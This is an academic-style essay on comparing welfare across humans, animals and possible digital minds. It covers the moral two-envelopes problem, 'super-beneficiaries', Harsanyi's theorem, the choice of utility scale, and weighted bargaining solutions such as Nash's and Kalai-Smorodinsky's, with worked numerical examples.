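A chicken is worth about half a human in human units, and about a fiftieth in chicken units. If the arbitrator can spare either one human or ten chickens the same harm, sparing the chickens is better by 5.05 to 1 in human units, but sparing the human is better by 50.5 to 10 in chicken units. The arbitrator's beliefs are the same in both calculations, but the choice of unit changes which possibility dominates the average. More is at stake if chickens matter equally when the human's value is held fixed, and if humans matter a hundred times as much when the chicken's value is held fixed.

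The name comes from an older puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you are holding one of them. The other seems equally likely to contain half or double your amount, which averages 1.25 times what you have. So you should apparently swap, but you could then use the same reasoning to justify swapping back.

Brian Tomasik applied the puzzle to moral weights in Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*. He thinks it can be solved when the uncertainty is factual. If happiness were a certain kind of neural firing, and scientists had measured it in humans but not in elephants, they could keep the human figure fixed and average over the possible elephant figures. When the uncertainty is moral, he sees no correct way to scale the theories against each other. Multiplying all the numbers in a theory that favors big brains by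 1,000 wouldn't change which actions it recommends, but would make its influence on an average with another theory 1,000 times as great. He prefers an imagined parliament in which each theory has a faction, and the factions bargain over how to split the resources. In the chicken case, one faction could spend its share on humans and the other on chickens.

*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* defends the use of human units in the welfare-range estimates. Humans know from experience how much a pricked finger hurts, and the pain is the same whichever theory about neurons or behaviour is true. We do not know what a chicken feels, so the chicken's figure should vary with the theory while the human's stays at 1. Because the project assumes hedonism throughout, its uncertainty is mostly about what animals feel, not about what matters.

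One critic in the discussion below the essay imagined a human and an alien who each see a friend drift off into space and can rescue only one of the two friends. Each thinks the other species has a 50% chance of having as many neurons as their own, a 25% chance of having a tenth as many and a 25% chance of having ten times as many. If moral weight is proportional to neurons, each calculates that the stranger's expected worth is 3.025 times that of their own friend. The human therefore wants to save the alien and the alien wants to save the human, although their situations are identical. The essay's defender answered that the two have different evidence, since each knows only their own experience from the inside. That answer works better for felt pain than for neurons, because people can't learn how many neurons they have from having a headache.

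Another critic described someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain. This person has no idea what either species feels and is indifferent between helping a human and helping an alien, so they accept a penny to help the human. Once they start having human experiences again, they measure everything in human units, decide that helping the alien is worth more and pay two pennies to switch to helping the alien, so they are certain to lose a penny overall. One reply was that real people never start from such ignorance. Another was that a person with sensible prior expectations, on finding their own experiences surprisingly intense, would think it less likely that the alien's are twice as intense. The critic accepted this, but pointed out that we would all then have to ask whether pain hurts more than we should have expected before we ever felt any. It isn't clear that this question makes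 sense.

Using human units seems defensible when the arbitrator is unsure how much a chicken feels. It is harder to defend if the figure of 1 comes from Singer's view and 0.01 from a hierarchy like Kagan's. A person can tell by introspection how bad a toothache feels, but not how much of its importance comes from their status.

Even with human units, an average can depend heavily on unlikely possibilities. In the estimates that include neuron counts, the median for shrimp is 0.029 but the mean is 0.19. An arbitrator who maximises expected welfare would use the mean, which is more than six times the median. Assumptions about how welfare grows with body size or activity can matter even more. *Metabolic rate and welfare of animal populations* assumes that an organism's welfare rises with its metabolic rate to some uncertain power, and concludes that soil organisms, microorganisms or trees could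 dominate total welfare.

### Digital super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom argue that people may eventually be able to build utility monsters as conscious software. Because they think the word "monster" could be offensive, they use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

They describe nine ways such a being could arise. The most straightforward is that it needs fewer resources to live. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Another is that it thinks faster. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with enough hardware might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

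Designers could also leave out boredom and satiety, which limit how long people enjoy anything, and they might create more intense pleasures than any human can feel. Evolution probably favored a capacity for extreme pain over one for extreme pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal adds much to them.

If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, a digital mind could want something trivial to satisfy, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist. It might also have stronger preferences than humans do, though it is hard to compare the strength of preferences between minds. If welfare includes knowledge, achievement and friendship, a digital mind might exceed humans in those. Changing the size of minds could also increase the welfare produced from the same resources. If a mind's welfare grows more slowly with size than the resources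 it needs, many tiny minds would produce the most welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would. It would be a coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most.

The last of the nine is rapid copying, which Shulman and Bostrom put first. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this confuses individual and collective claims. A million digital minds, each with the same resources as a human and the same ability to benefit from more, would together have far more welfare than the human. But another unit of resources would do no more good for any of them than for the human, so none of them is a super-beneficiary. The group might still be due most of the resources because so many of its members have ordinary claims. How far copying should increase a party's share is a separate problem.

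Mathers has doubts about the pleasure routes too. A mind that never tires of one good has little reason to move on to others, which would be a defect if the best lives contain a balance of goods. He also suspects that the most intense pleasure possible may be the same for every conscious mind. If so, no mind could feel more intense pleasure than a human can, but chickens, if they are conscious, could feel pleasure just as intense. Digital minds could still get more welfare from the same resources because of their low costs and high speeds.

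A super-beneficiary gets more welfare than a human from the same resource, while a *super-patient* has a higher moral status, so the same amount of welfare counts for more. The two can look identical in a weighted sum. For example, 100 points of welfare with a weight of 1 contribute as much as 1 point with a weight of 100. But someone who accepts Rawls's idea that moral status is a range property, which everyone above a minimum has equally, can reject super-patients. This idea doesn't protect humans from super-beneficiaries, because a rule that maximises the sum would give super-beneficiaries nearly everything even if their status were only equal to ours. Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on super-beneficiaries for this reason.

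They also show how such beings could strain policies that don't aim to maximise welfare. If a state paid the same basic income to humans and to a fast-growing digital population, the payment might fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead spent the money to sustain as much life as possible, nearly all of it would go to digital minds. Mathers replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that other citizens can't get, and few people consider this unfair. A state could likewise pay humans more because they need more to live on. This reply assumes that equality means meeting everyone's needs, and an arbitrator who maximises total welfare has no reason to accept that assumption.

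One response is to avoid creating super-beneficiaries. Nicholas Agar argues that humans have moral reason to oppose creating "posthumans" whose claims would override their own. Some philosophers also hold that morality is about making people happy, not creating happy people, so nobody has a duty to create blissful minds. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view gives people no reason to protect future generations from climate change. But as Mathers points out, someone can consider creating happy people morally neutral and still think it wrong to let future people come to harm.

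### Small shares for humans

If super-beneficiaries come to exist, Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives them 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian who adds up welfare would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they suggest, it may be over 90% as good as humans having everything, because digital minds would make the economy astronomically rich.

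The utilitarian's figure is easy to justify. If super-beneficiaries gain in proportion to what they receive, giving up a ten-thousandth of the resources loses them a ten-thousandth of the welfare. The human figure is harder to justify, and Mathers notes that the paper doesn't spell out the argument for it, which presumably relies on diminishing returns. The returns would have to diminish very steeply. If human welfare followed the square root of resources, a 0.01% share would provide only 1% of the welfare that humans could get from everything. With a logarithmic curve, it would provide 90% only if the whole economy were 10⁴⁰ times the size at which human welfare is zero. The claim is much more plausible if human welfare has a ceiling and a tiny share of a vast economy comes close to it, though Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that humans might find new and expensive ways to live much better.

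The compromise may be harder to keep than to reach, since the digital minds could come to outnumber and outpace humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to uphold the compromise. They also ask whether it is acceptable to engineer a being's preferences so that it consents.

The compromise doesn't change utilitarianism's ranking, which still puts a world of only super-beneficiaries at the top. A defender of humans could instead look for a theory that ranks a mixed world higher. Ordinary prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off, doesn't do this, because replacing one happy human with ten happier digital minds still increases the total, however little the extra bliss counts. *Group prioritarianism* applies the same idea to groups, so that further welfare matters less the more welfare a group already has.

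The human share depends on how the value of a group's welfare increases with the amount of welfare. Suppose that value is the square root of the group's welfare, and that digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of resources as humans do. The best division then gives humans about 0.1%. If digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get about 0.01%, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If the value is instead the logarithm of the group's welfare, each group gets half, however efficient the digital minds are. Maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product, so this version gives the Nash solution for two groups whose fallback is zero.

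Group prioritarianism also depends on what counts as a group. If every individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all beings form a single group, a world of super-beneficiaries ranks best again. Splitting a group can even appear to improve the world. Under the square-root rule, a society with 1,000 points of welfare has a value of about 32. If it oppresses its bald members just enough to make them a separate group, leaving them with 499 points and everyone else with 500, its value rises to about 45. A group prioritarian can avoid this result by holding that worlds containing different groups are incomparable, but then creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either.

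## Finding a common scale before weights can be equal

Every total in the 100-unit case relied on the stipulation that A's and B's welfare numbers share a unit. Without it, giving each party a weight of 1 doesn't determine a division. A's choices among gambles fit √x, 2√x and 4√x equally well. With both weights at 1, the sum is largest at 20 units for A and 80 for B if the arbitrator uses √x for A, at 50 each with 2√x, and at 80 for A and 20 for B with 4√x. The division changes even though nothing about A has changed.

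Doubling a party's utility numbers has the same effect on a sum as doubling its weight. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known early utilitarian, wrote of adding one person's happiness to another's that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, 2009). He recommended adding them anyway, and Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the classical utilitarians said very little to justify doing so.

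### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi tried to supply the missing justification. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, considered a fixed group of individuals who rank outcomes and lotteries over those outcomes. His theorem has three main assumptions:

- Each individual's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
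- The arbitrator's overall ranking obeys them too.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the arbitrator, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the arbitrator strictly prefers it.

It follows that the arbitrator ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities,

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add a condition that Harsanyi left implicit. For each individual there must be two lotteries between which only that individual has a preference. The weights are then positive, and unique once someone has chosen the utility scales.

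The single dose of painkiller shows why the result is a sum. Let each party's utility be 1 with the dose and 0 without it. A coin toss for the dose gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose another treatment would give each of them 0.5 for certain. Both parties are indifferent between the treatment and the toss, so the arbitrator must be too. The arbitrator must then place the treatment's value halfway between the values of A getting the dose and B getting it. The same reasoning applies to any other probabilities, so the arbitrator's value for an outcome must be a weighted sum of the two parties' utilities.

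This argument doesn't make the weights equal. An arbitrator could satisfy all three assumptions while valuing A's getting the dose at 1, B's getting it at 3 and the treatment at 2. The arbitrator could then claim to use equal weights by measuring B's utility from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1.

The assumptions are also open to doubt. If the weights are equal, the arbitrator must be indifferent between tossing a coin and handing the dose to A, although many people think the toss is fairer. Greaves cites Peter Diamond among those who question whether an overall ranking must obey expected utility theory.

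### The impartial observer

Harsanyi needed a different argument for equal weights, and he had published one in 1953. In it, an observer imagines having an equal chance of being any member of society. If the observer knew they would be a particular member, they would rank outcomes as that member does. An observer who obeys expected utility theory then maximises the average of everyone's utility, so in a society of n individuals each has a weight of 1/n.

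The observer still needs a common scale. In the 100-unit case, splitting the grain evenly gives the observer an expected utility of 10.6, while giving 20 units to A and 80 to B gives 11.2. If the observer measures A's utility as 2√x instead, the even split gives 14.1 and the uneven one 13.4. Equal chances make the weights equal on whatever scale the observer uses, but they don't determine the scale. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorems establish at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information about the individuals is available.

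Rawls also used a veil of ignorance, but argued that someone behind it would make the worst position as good as possible. On the original scale, that means 80 units for A and 20 for B, which gives both a utility of 8.9. Applying this rule also requires comparable utilities, because we have to identify who is worst off.

### Utility and welfare

Sen also objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices between gambles and may not measure welfare. John Weymark later formalised this objection.

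Suppose each party's welfare is proportional to the grain it gets, so 25 units provide a quarter of the welfare of 100. Both parties are cautious, though, and would accept 25 units for certain instead of a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Their choices fit a utility of √x, where x is the amount of grain, although their welfare is proportional to x. An arbitrator who adds up these utilities is adding square roots of welfare, which favours whoever has less. This may be a good rule, but it isn't utilitarian because it doesn't add up welfare itself.

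Harsanyi was not persuaded by Sen's distinction, which he called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". If a number represents someone's interests in every decision about policy, he saw no point in refusing to call it their welfare. Greaves defends him by arguing that words like "well-being" were imprecise before decision theory. People could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but they hadn't settled what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. Harsanyi could therefore use gambles to give such words a precise meaning without confusing two things that were already distinct. She thinks the rest of the dispute is about semantics.

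Her defence works best if welfare means getting what one prefers. It is less convincing to a hedonist who believes that some pains really are twice as intense as others. On that view, the gambles a hen would accept are at most evidence about its pain. Her defence also concerns the size of improvements within one life, so we can't use it to compare A with B.

One response is to infer the comparison from the arbitrator's choices. If the arbitrator is indifferent between a given gain for A and a given gain for B, this implies an exchange rate between the two gains. But as Karni and Weymark point out, the resulting weights still depend on which utility functions represent the parties, so the choice of scale needs a separate justification.

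### From worst to best

An arbitrator could give everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and everyone's best a utility of 1:

Uᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ).

*Relative utilitarianism* adds up these rescaled utilities. In the 100-unit case, A's √x and B's 2√x both become √x/10, so each gets 50 units. The rescaling removes the factor of 2, and therefore the information that B gets twice as much welfare as A from the same amount.

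In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens derived the rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. One of Arrow's axioms requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. They mainly dropped the part of this axiom that rules out considering how strong people's preferences are.

Karni and Weymark instead add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's assumptions. If two individuals have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the arbitrator must be indifferent too. They measure strength in probabilities. If A finds one lottery as good as an 80% chance of A's best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, and another as good as a 50% chance of each, A's strength of preference between them is 0.3. If B's opposite preference also has a strength of 0.3, the arbitrator's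 indifference requires 0.3w₁ − 0.3w₂ = 0, so A's and B's weights, w₁ and w₂, must be equal.

This derives equal weights only because the axiom treats a 0.3 change in probability as equally important for everyone. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this is a moral judgement, which treats individuals as having equal capacities for well-being whether or not they do.

They also identify a failure of the rule, in which a new option can reverse the ranking of two old ones. For example, two farmers are deciding what to do with a shared field when Farmer 1 learns that a vineyard is possible. Measured from a bare field, Farmer 1 likes the vineyard twice as much as an orchard.

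| Option | Farmer 1, before | Farmer 2 | Total, before | Farmer 1, after | Total, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Pasture | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bare field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vineyard | – | 0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The orchard wins before the vineyard becomes an option, and the pasture wins afterwards, even though neither farmer has changed their mind about the orchard or the pasture. Farmer 1 has lost influence over that choice only because there is now an option they like better.

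Farmer 2 could also have won by falsely claiming at the start that an orchard was no better than a bare field. The orchard's total would then have fallen to 1.0, and the pasture would have won with 1.4. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on rescaling methods, states that no such method avoids both kinds of problem if it is efficient and doesn't let one party dictate the outcome. In fact, no method that meets those two conditions avoids either problem.

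The arbitrator could set the endpoints of each party's scale using their full range of preferences instead of the options at hand, so that a new option would rarely move the endpoints. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that this is the only correct way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, if any comparison is possible. His argument, which doesn't appeal to fairness, is that someone at the bottom of their ranking has no satisfied preferences, so two people at the bottom must be equally badly off in this respect.

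People who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off under the rule, since their actual lives are further from the top of their scales. Hausman accepts that such results are implausible and concludes that welfare can't be the satisfaction of preferences. In a note on Hausman's article, Weintraub argues that he fails to show the rule is the only possible one. She adds that his demand for ethically acceptable comparisons could undermine other plausible theories of the good.

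Adding up utilities after scaling each being's from 0 to 1 gives extra influence to beings with modest desires. For example, a being might mildly prefer a lamp to be lit and care about nothing else, while the same electricity could power a machine that saves a person's hand, which is worth 0.1 on the person's scale. Lighting the lamp moves the modest being from 0 to 1, so the sum favors saving hands only if the electricity could save the hands of more than ten such people.

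Between species, the rule gives every being the same distance from worst to best. One commenter on Hausman's argument objected that the rule would make a bacterium's whole range as important as a human's, which is a problem only if bacteria have preferences that matter. Hens are a harder case, because Rethink Priorities' median estimate puts a hen's welfare range at about a third of a human's, while the 0–1 scale makes the two ranges equal by definition. On that scale, moving four hens out of cages would gain the equivalent of one year of healthy human life, compared with about twelve hens under the median estimate.

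### Equal variance

Sen doubted that the 0–1 scale was uniquely fair. An arbitrator could instead set each party's worst outcome to 0 and make its utilities over all the options add up to 1. But suppose E dislikes only the last of four options, while F likes only the last. E's utilities become 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and F's become 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their preferences are exact opposites, yet F has three times as much influence.

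Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, use cases like this to test which scale gives "equal say". They are mainly interested in someone who is uncertain between moral theories, but the arithmetic is the same for parties. Their preferred method gives every party's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely the numbers spread around their average. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) achieves this:

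Zᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − meanᵢ) / standard deviationᵢ.

One argument for equalising the variance of each party's utilities starts from the premise that a party has no say if it is indifferent between all the options. A party's say can then be measured as the distance between its utilities and the nearest set in which every option has the same utility. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal distances mean equal variances. But another mathematically natural definition of distance gives the 0–1 scale, so this argument doesn't settle the matter. A second argument compares how much each party could expect to gain, measured by its own utilities, from slightly more voting power. This also supports equal variance. If the comparison counts only the chance of changing the outcome, and ignores how much the change matters, it supports a different method.

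To see how the two scales differ, suppose a village has four possible sites for a well. C can reach only the north and east sites. D likes the south site best and the north site least.

| Site | C, 0 to 1 | D, 0 to 1 | C, equal variance | D, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 |
| East | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.41 |
| West | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

East has the highest total on both scales. If the east site turns out dry and the arbitrator keeps the same scales, north and south tie on the 0–1 scale, while south wins on the equal-variance scale. C has an extreme preference about every site, so equalising the variance shrinks the gap between C's best and worst sites relative to D's.

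Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's example of Sophie makes the motivation for this clearer. Sophie could lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids lying. On the 0–1 scale, the lie is as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first, so she must not lie. The authors find this conclusion incredible. It arises because everyday choices reach the ends of the scale on the theory that forbids lying, while only extraordinary events do on the utilitarian one.

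However, the variance depends on which options are on the list. For example, the list could include eight more well sites, all out of C's reach. If D likes four of them as much as south and dislikes the other four as much as north, the distance from worst to best becomes 2.68 for C and 2.19 for D, so north beats south. Yet neither party feels any differently about north or south, and the added sites don't affect the 0–1 scale.

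Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommend fixing the scales across all the decisions someone might face, weighted by how likely each was before any evidence came in. An arbitrator who rescales for each decision separately can end up recommending A over B, B over C, and C over A. Using all possible decisions avoids these cycles and allows some decisions to matter more to one party than to another. They admit that this would be much harder to apply. It would be harder still when the parties are a hen and a person, because someone has to decide which possible lives to include.

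Equalizing variance also erases differences in capacity. In the 100-unit case, it turns √x and 2√x into the same function, so A and B get 50 units each. It would also give the being with the lamp as much say as a person.

### Money

If A and B both have money, an arbitrator can ask how much each would pay for an outcome. This comparison is simplest if each party's utility has the form

uᵢ = vᵢ(x) + mᵢ,

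where vᵢ(x) is the value of outcome x in dollars and mᵢ is the party's money. The arbitrator picks the outcome with the largest total value, and the parties can then share the gain through payments.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an essay in favour of this approach, describes two people splitting a pile of tokens. Say there are 100, and Alice can exchange each for a penny and Bob for $10 million. On the 0–1 scale their situations look the same, so each gets 50 tokens, which are worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If payments are possible, Bob can take all the tokens and give Alice half of the resulting billion dollars. Bob has as much as before, and Alice has $500 million. The price Bob would pay for a token shows whether he really gets more from it or just uses bigger numbers, which the 0–1 scale can't show.

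The price measures what the tokens are worth to Bob in dollars, and converting that to welfare requires knowing how much welfare he gets from a dollar. Suppose two people need the same dose of painkiller, and each person's welfare from money is the natural logarithm of their wealth. Someone with wealth M who would gain b in welfare from the dose is willing to pay up to M(1 − e⁻ᵇ), which is proportional to wealth for a given b.

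| Person | Wealth | Welfare gain from the dose | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $100,000 | 0.1 | $9,516 |
| Poor | $1,000 | 1.0 | $632 |

The rich person gains a tenth as much from the dose but bids 15 times as much for it. In the discussion below the essay, its author acknowledges that bids measure how much people value something only if everyone has enough money to express their preferences.

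An obvious correction is to give a rich person's dollar less weight than a poor person's. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* describes how earlier economists such as Edgeworth and Pigou used this idea to support progressive taxation, until Lionel Robbins pointed out that it depends on comparing one person's utility with another's. The correction may still be reasonable, but it needs other evidence about welfare, so money alone can't supply the common scale.

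Animals have no money, so a dollar scale counts only what people would pay on their behalf. Using a good that both hens and people eat, such as grain, wouldn't solve this. A hen that would give up a week's food to leave its cage is offering less than a kilogram of grain, while a person who would give up a week's food for something is offering many times as much. The person's preference would count for more simply because people eat more.

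### Comparing different kinds of beings

A scale based on feelings might suit beings of different kinds better. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends interpersonal comparisons using Francis Edgeworth's idea of taking the smallest noticeable increase in happiness as the unit. But this unit may not be the same size for every being. In Fischer's example of two animals whose worst pain is equally bad, counting noticeable steps would make that pain much more important in the animal that distinguishes finer grades.

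| Scale | What it makes equal | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | The distance from each party's worst outcome to its best | Parties with modest desires |
| Equal variance | The spread of each party's utilities over a list of options | Parties that care a lot about a few options and little about the rest |
| Money | The importance of a dollar to each party | Rich parties |
| Noticeable steps | The smallest difference each being can feel | Beings that feel finer differences |

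The 0–1 and equal-variance scales are impartial in that they apply the same formula to every party's preferences, whatever kind of being the party is. This suits a committee whose members should have equal influence. But it differs from Singer's equal consideration of interests, because a being that can suffer only slightly gets as much influence as one that can suffer terribly. Money gives equal purchasing power to equal amounts of wealth, not to each being. None of the four scales is neutral between kinds of beings if neutrality means that equal amounts of welfare count equally.

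A scale that is neutral in that sense requires an estimate of each being's welfare range. If r is that range, U is the being's utility on the 0–1 scale and w is the importance of a point of its welfare, the being contributes w × r × U to the total. For example, suppose a hen would move a quarter of the way up its scale by leaving a cage, and a person would move a tenth of the way up theirs by getting a treatment. If both ranges are 1, the hen's gain is larger, 0.25 against 0.1. If the hen's range is 0.332 and the person's is still 1, the hen's gain is smaller, 0.083 against 0.1. The hen's w is 1 in both cases, so the second calculation doesn't treat a point of its welfare as less important.

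A being's range r and status w affect the sum only through their product, so a difference in range can have the same effect as a difference in status, as with super-beneficiaries and super-patients. Equal moral worth requires w to be the same for every being, so nobody can tell whether an arbitrator respects it without knowing how the arbitrator arrived at r. The estimates of r are also very uncertain, and averaging them raises the two-envelopes problem. Combining them with U assumes that a hen's preferences reflect how it feels.

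An arbitrator with no usable estimate of r could use Nash's solution, which doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*).

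## How a weight changes the proposed division

Nash's solution ignores the scale of each party's utility, so an arbitrator can't make A's welfare count double by multiplying A's utility by 2. The same multiplication raises A's share under some other rules and lowers it under one.

We can calculate this exactly in the 100-unit case. A gets √x from x units, B gets 2√y from y units, x + y = 100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

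### Four rules with equal weights

The *utilitarian sum* is √x + 2√y. It is largest when the next unit adds the same value for both parties, so 1/(2√x) = 1/√y. This gives y = 4x, which is again 20 units for A and 80 for B.

*Nash's solution* maximises the product of the two gains over the fallback. The product is √x × 2√y = 2√(xy), which is largest when x = y, so each party gets 50.

The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, from 1975, expresses each party's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain and makes the smaller fraction as large as possible. A could gain at most 10 and B at most 20, so the fractions are √x/10 and 2√y/20. Each party again gets 50.

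The *egalitarian solution* makes the gains equal. Setting √x = 2√y gives x = 4y, so A gets 80 units and B gets 20, as under Rawls's rule.

Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agree here only because the two curves have the same shape. They differ in Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation, where the Union's utility was 1 − t and the candidate country's was √t. Nash's tariff of one-third gives the Union 0.67 and the candidate 0.58. Kalai-Smorodinsky sets 1 − t equal to √t, which gives a tariff of 0.38 and a utility of 0.62 for each side. According to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), this is typical, since Nash's solution tends to respond more strongly when one side has an advantage.

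Nash listed properties that a good solution should have and proved that only his rule has them all. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, put the four properties in words:

- *Pareto optimality*: the agreement lies on the Pareto frontier.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying a party's utility by a positive number doesn't change the agreement.
- *Symmetry*: parties with the same utility function and the same fallback end up with the same utility.
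- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing an option that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change the agreement.

Most of the criticism concerns the last property. Suppose A's barn holds only 50 units, and A has no use for grain that doesn't fit. The even split is still possible, so Nash's solution still gives each party 50. But A's largest possible gain falls from 10 to 7.1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gains, now gives A 33.3 units and B 66.7. The game theorist William Thomson asked why the compromise shouldn't move against a party when most of the lost options were ones that favored that party.

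Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, suggests that the answer depends on the purpose. If the solution should reflect bargaining power, the size of the barn may matter. If the arbitrator already has a formula for how good each outcome is, the objection is no longer persuasive, because removing other outcomes doesn't make the best one any worse. An arbitrator who cares about welfare would need another reason to take 17 units from A, who could have used all of them.

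Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the disputed property with *individual monotonicity*. Driesen (2012) explains in *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution* that under this property, a party must not lose when the set of feasible outcomes expands in its favour. Nash's solution can violate this. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) describes two problems, the larger of which contains every outcome of the smaller and some more. The Nash payoffs are 0.7 each in the smaller problem but 0.8 and 0.65 in the larger one, so the second party does worse even though the parties have only gained options.

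Under the egalitarian solution, no party can lose when the set of possible outcomes expands, however it expands. All outcomes with equal gains lie on a straight line from the fallback, and adding outcomes can only let the parties go further along it. But the rule lacks scale invariance, because the parties' gains can't be compared without a common unit. Nakamura shows that the utilitarian sum meets all the conditions he considers except scale invariance. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions another problem with using the sum as a bargaining rule, which is that it can leave a party worse off than its fallback. If A could get 25 units without B's consent, A would refuse the 20 that the sum assigns.

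In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2012), Rachmilevitch describes a basic division in bargaining theory. The size of a utility number has no meaning in Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's solutions, while the utilitarian and egalitarian rules use it as real information about the parties.

### A weight of 2 for A

Suppose the arbitrator gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1. The most direct way to use these weights is to multiply A's utility by 2 before applying the rule, so A's √x becomes 2√x.

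Doubling A's utility changes the sum to 2√x + 2√y. The two terms now have the same form, so A's share rises from 20 to 50. Nash's product becomes 2√x × 2√y, twice the old product for every division, so the same division is still best. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, A's largest possible gain also doubles, so the fraction of it that A receives stays at √x/10.

Under the egalitarian rule, the arbitrator now makes the smaller of 2√x and 2√y as large as possible by giving each agent 50. A's share falls from 80 to 50 because the rule helps whoever looks worse off, and doubling A's number makes A look twice as well off. With a weight of one millionth, A would get practically everything.

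Kagan's idea is that an animal's lower status should weaken the claim it has from being badly off. Under a rule that favours the worse off, welfare therefore has to be divided by status. If a mouse has 9 points of welfare and a status of 0.01, dividing gives 900, which treats the mouse as better off and weakens its claim. Multiplying would give 0.09 and strengthen the claim.

Each rule also has a weighted form in which a larger weight does favour the party that has it.

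In Nash's solution, a party's weight is the exponent on its gain. The arbitrator maximises (√x)² × 2√y = 2x√y. At the maximum, 1/x = 1/(2y), so x = 2y and A gets 66.7 units.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can be weighted by making A's fraction of its maximum utility twice B's, a version Driesen attributes to Thomson. Then √x/10 = 2 × √y/10, so x = 4y and A gets 80.

Under a weighted egalitarian rule, A can have a right to twice B's gain. In 1977 Kalai introduced such *proportional solutions*, which fix the ratio of gains in advance. Here √x = 2 × 2√y, so x = 16y and A gets 1600/17, or about 94.1.

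Relative utilitarianism adds up the agents' utilities after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) adds weights to this sum and interprets the weights as bargaining power. The weighted total is 2 × √x/10 + √y/10, which is largest when x = 4y, so A again gets 80.

| Rule | A's units with equal weights | After doubling A's utility | With a weight of 2 in the rule's own weighted form |
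|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of 0–1 utilities | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Egalitarian | 80 | 50 | 94.1 |

A weight of 2 can therefore give A anywhere from 50 to 94.1 units, depending on the rule. Two arbitrators who both count A double but use different rules may disagree more than two who give A different weights under the same rule.

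Fixed ratios of gains can also cause waste. If A's barn holds 50 units and the gains must be equal, A gets 50 and B gets 12.5, leaving 37.5 units that only B could use. The *leximin* rule avoids this by first making the worst-off party as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on, so B gets the rest. Driesen's weighted version does the same after rescaling utilities. It raises the parties' fractions in proportion to their weights until somebody can't gain more, then continues with the others.

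### Implied weights

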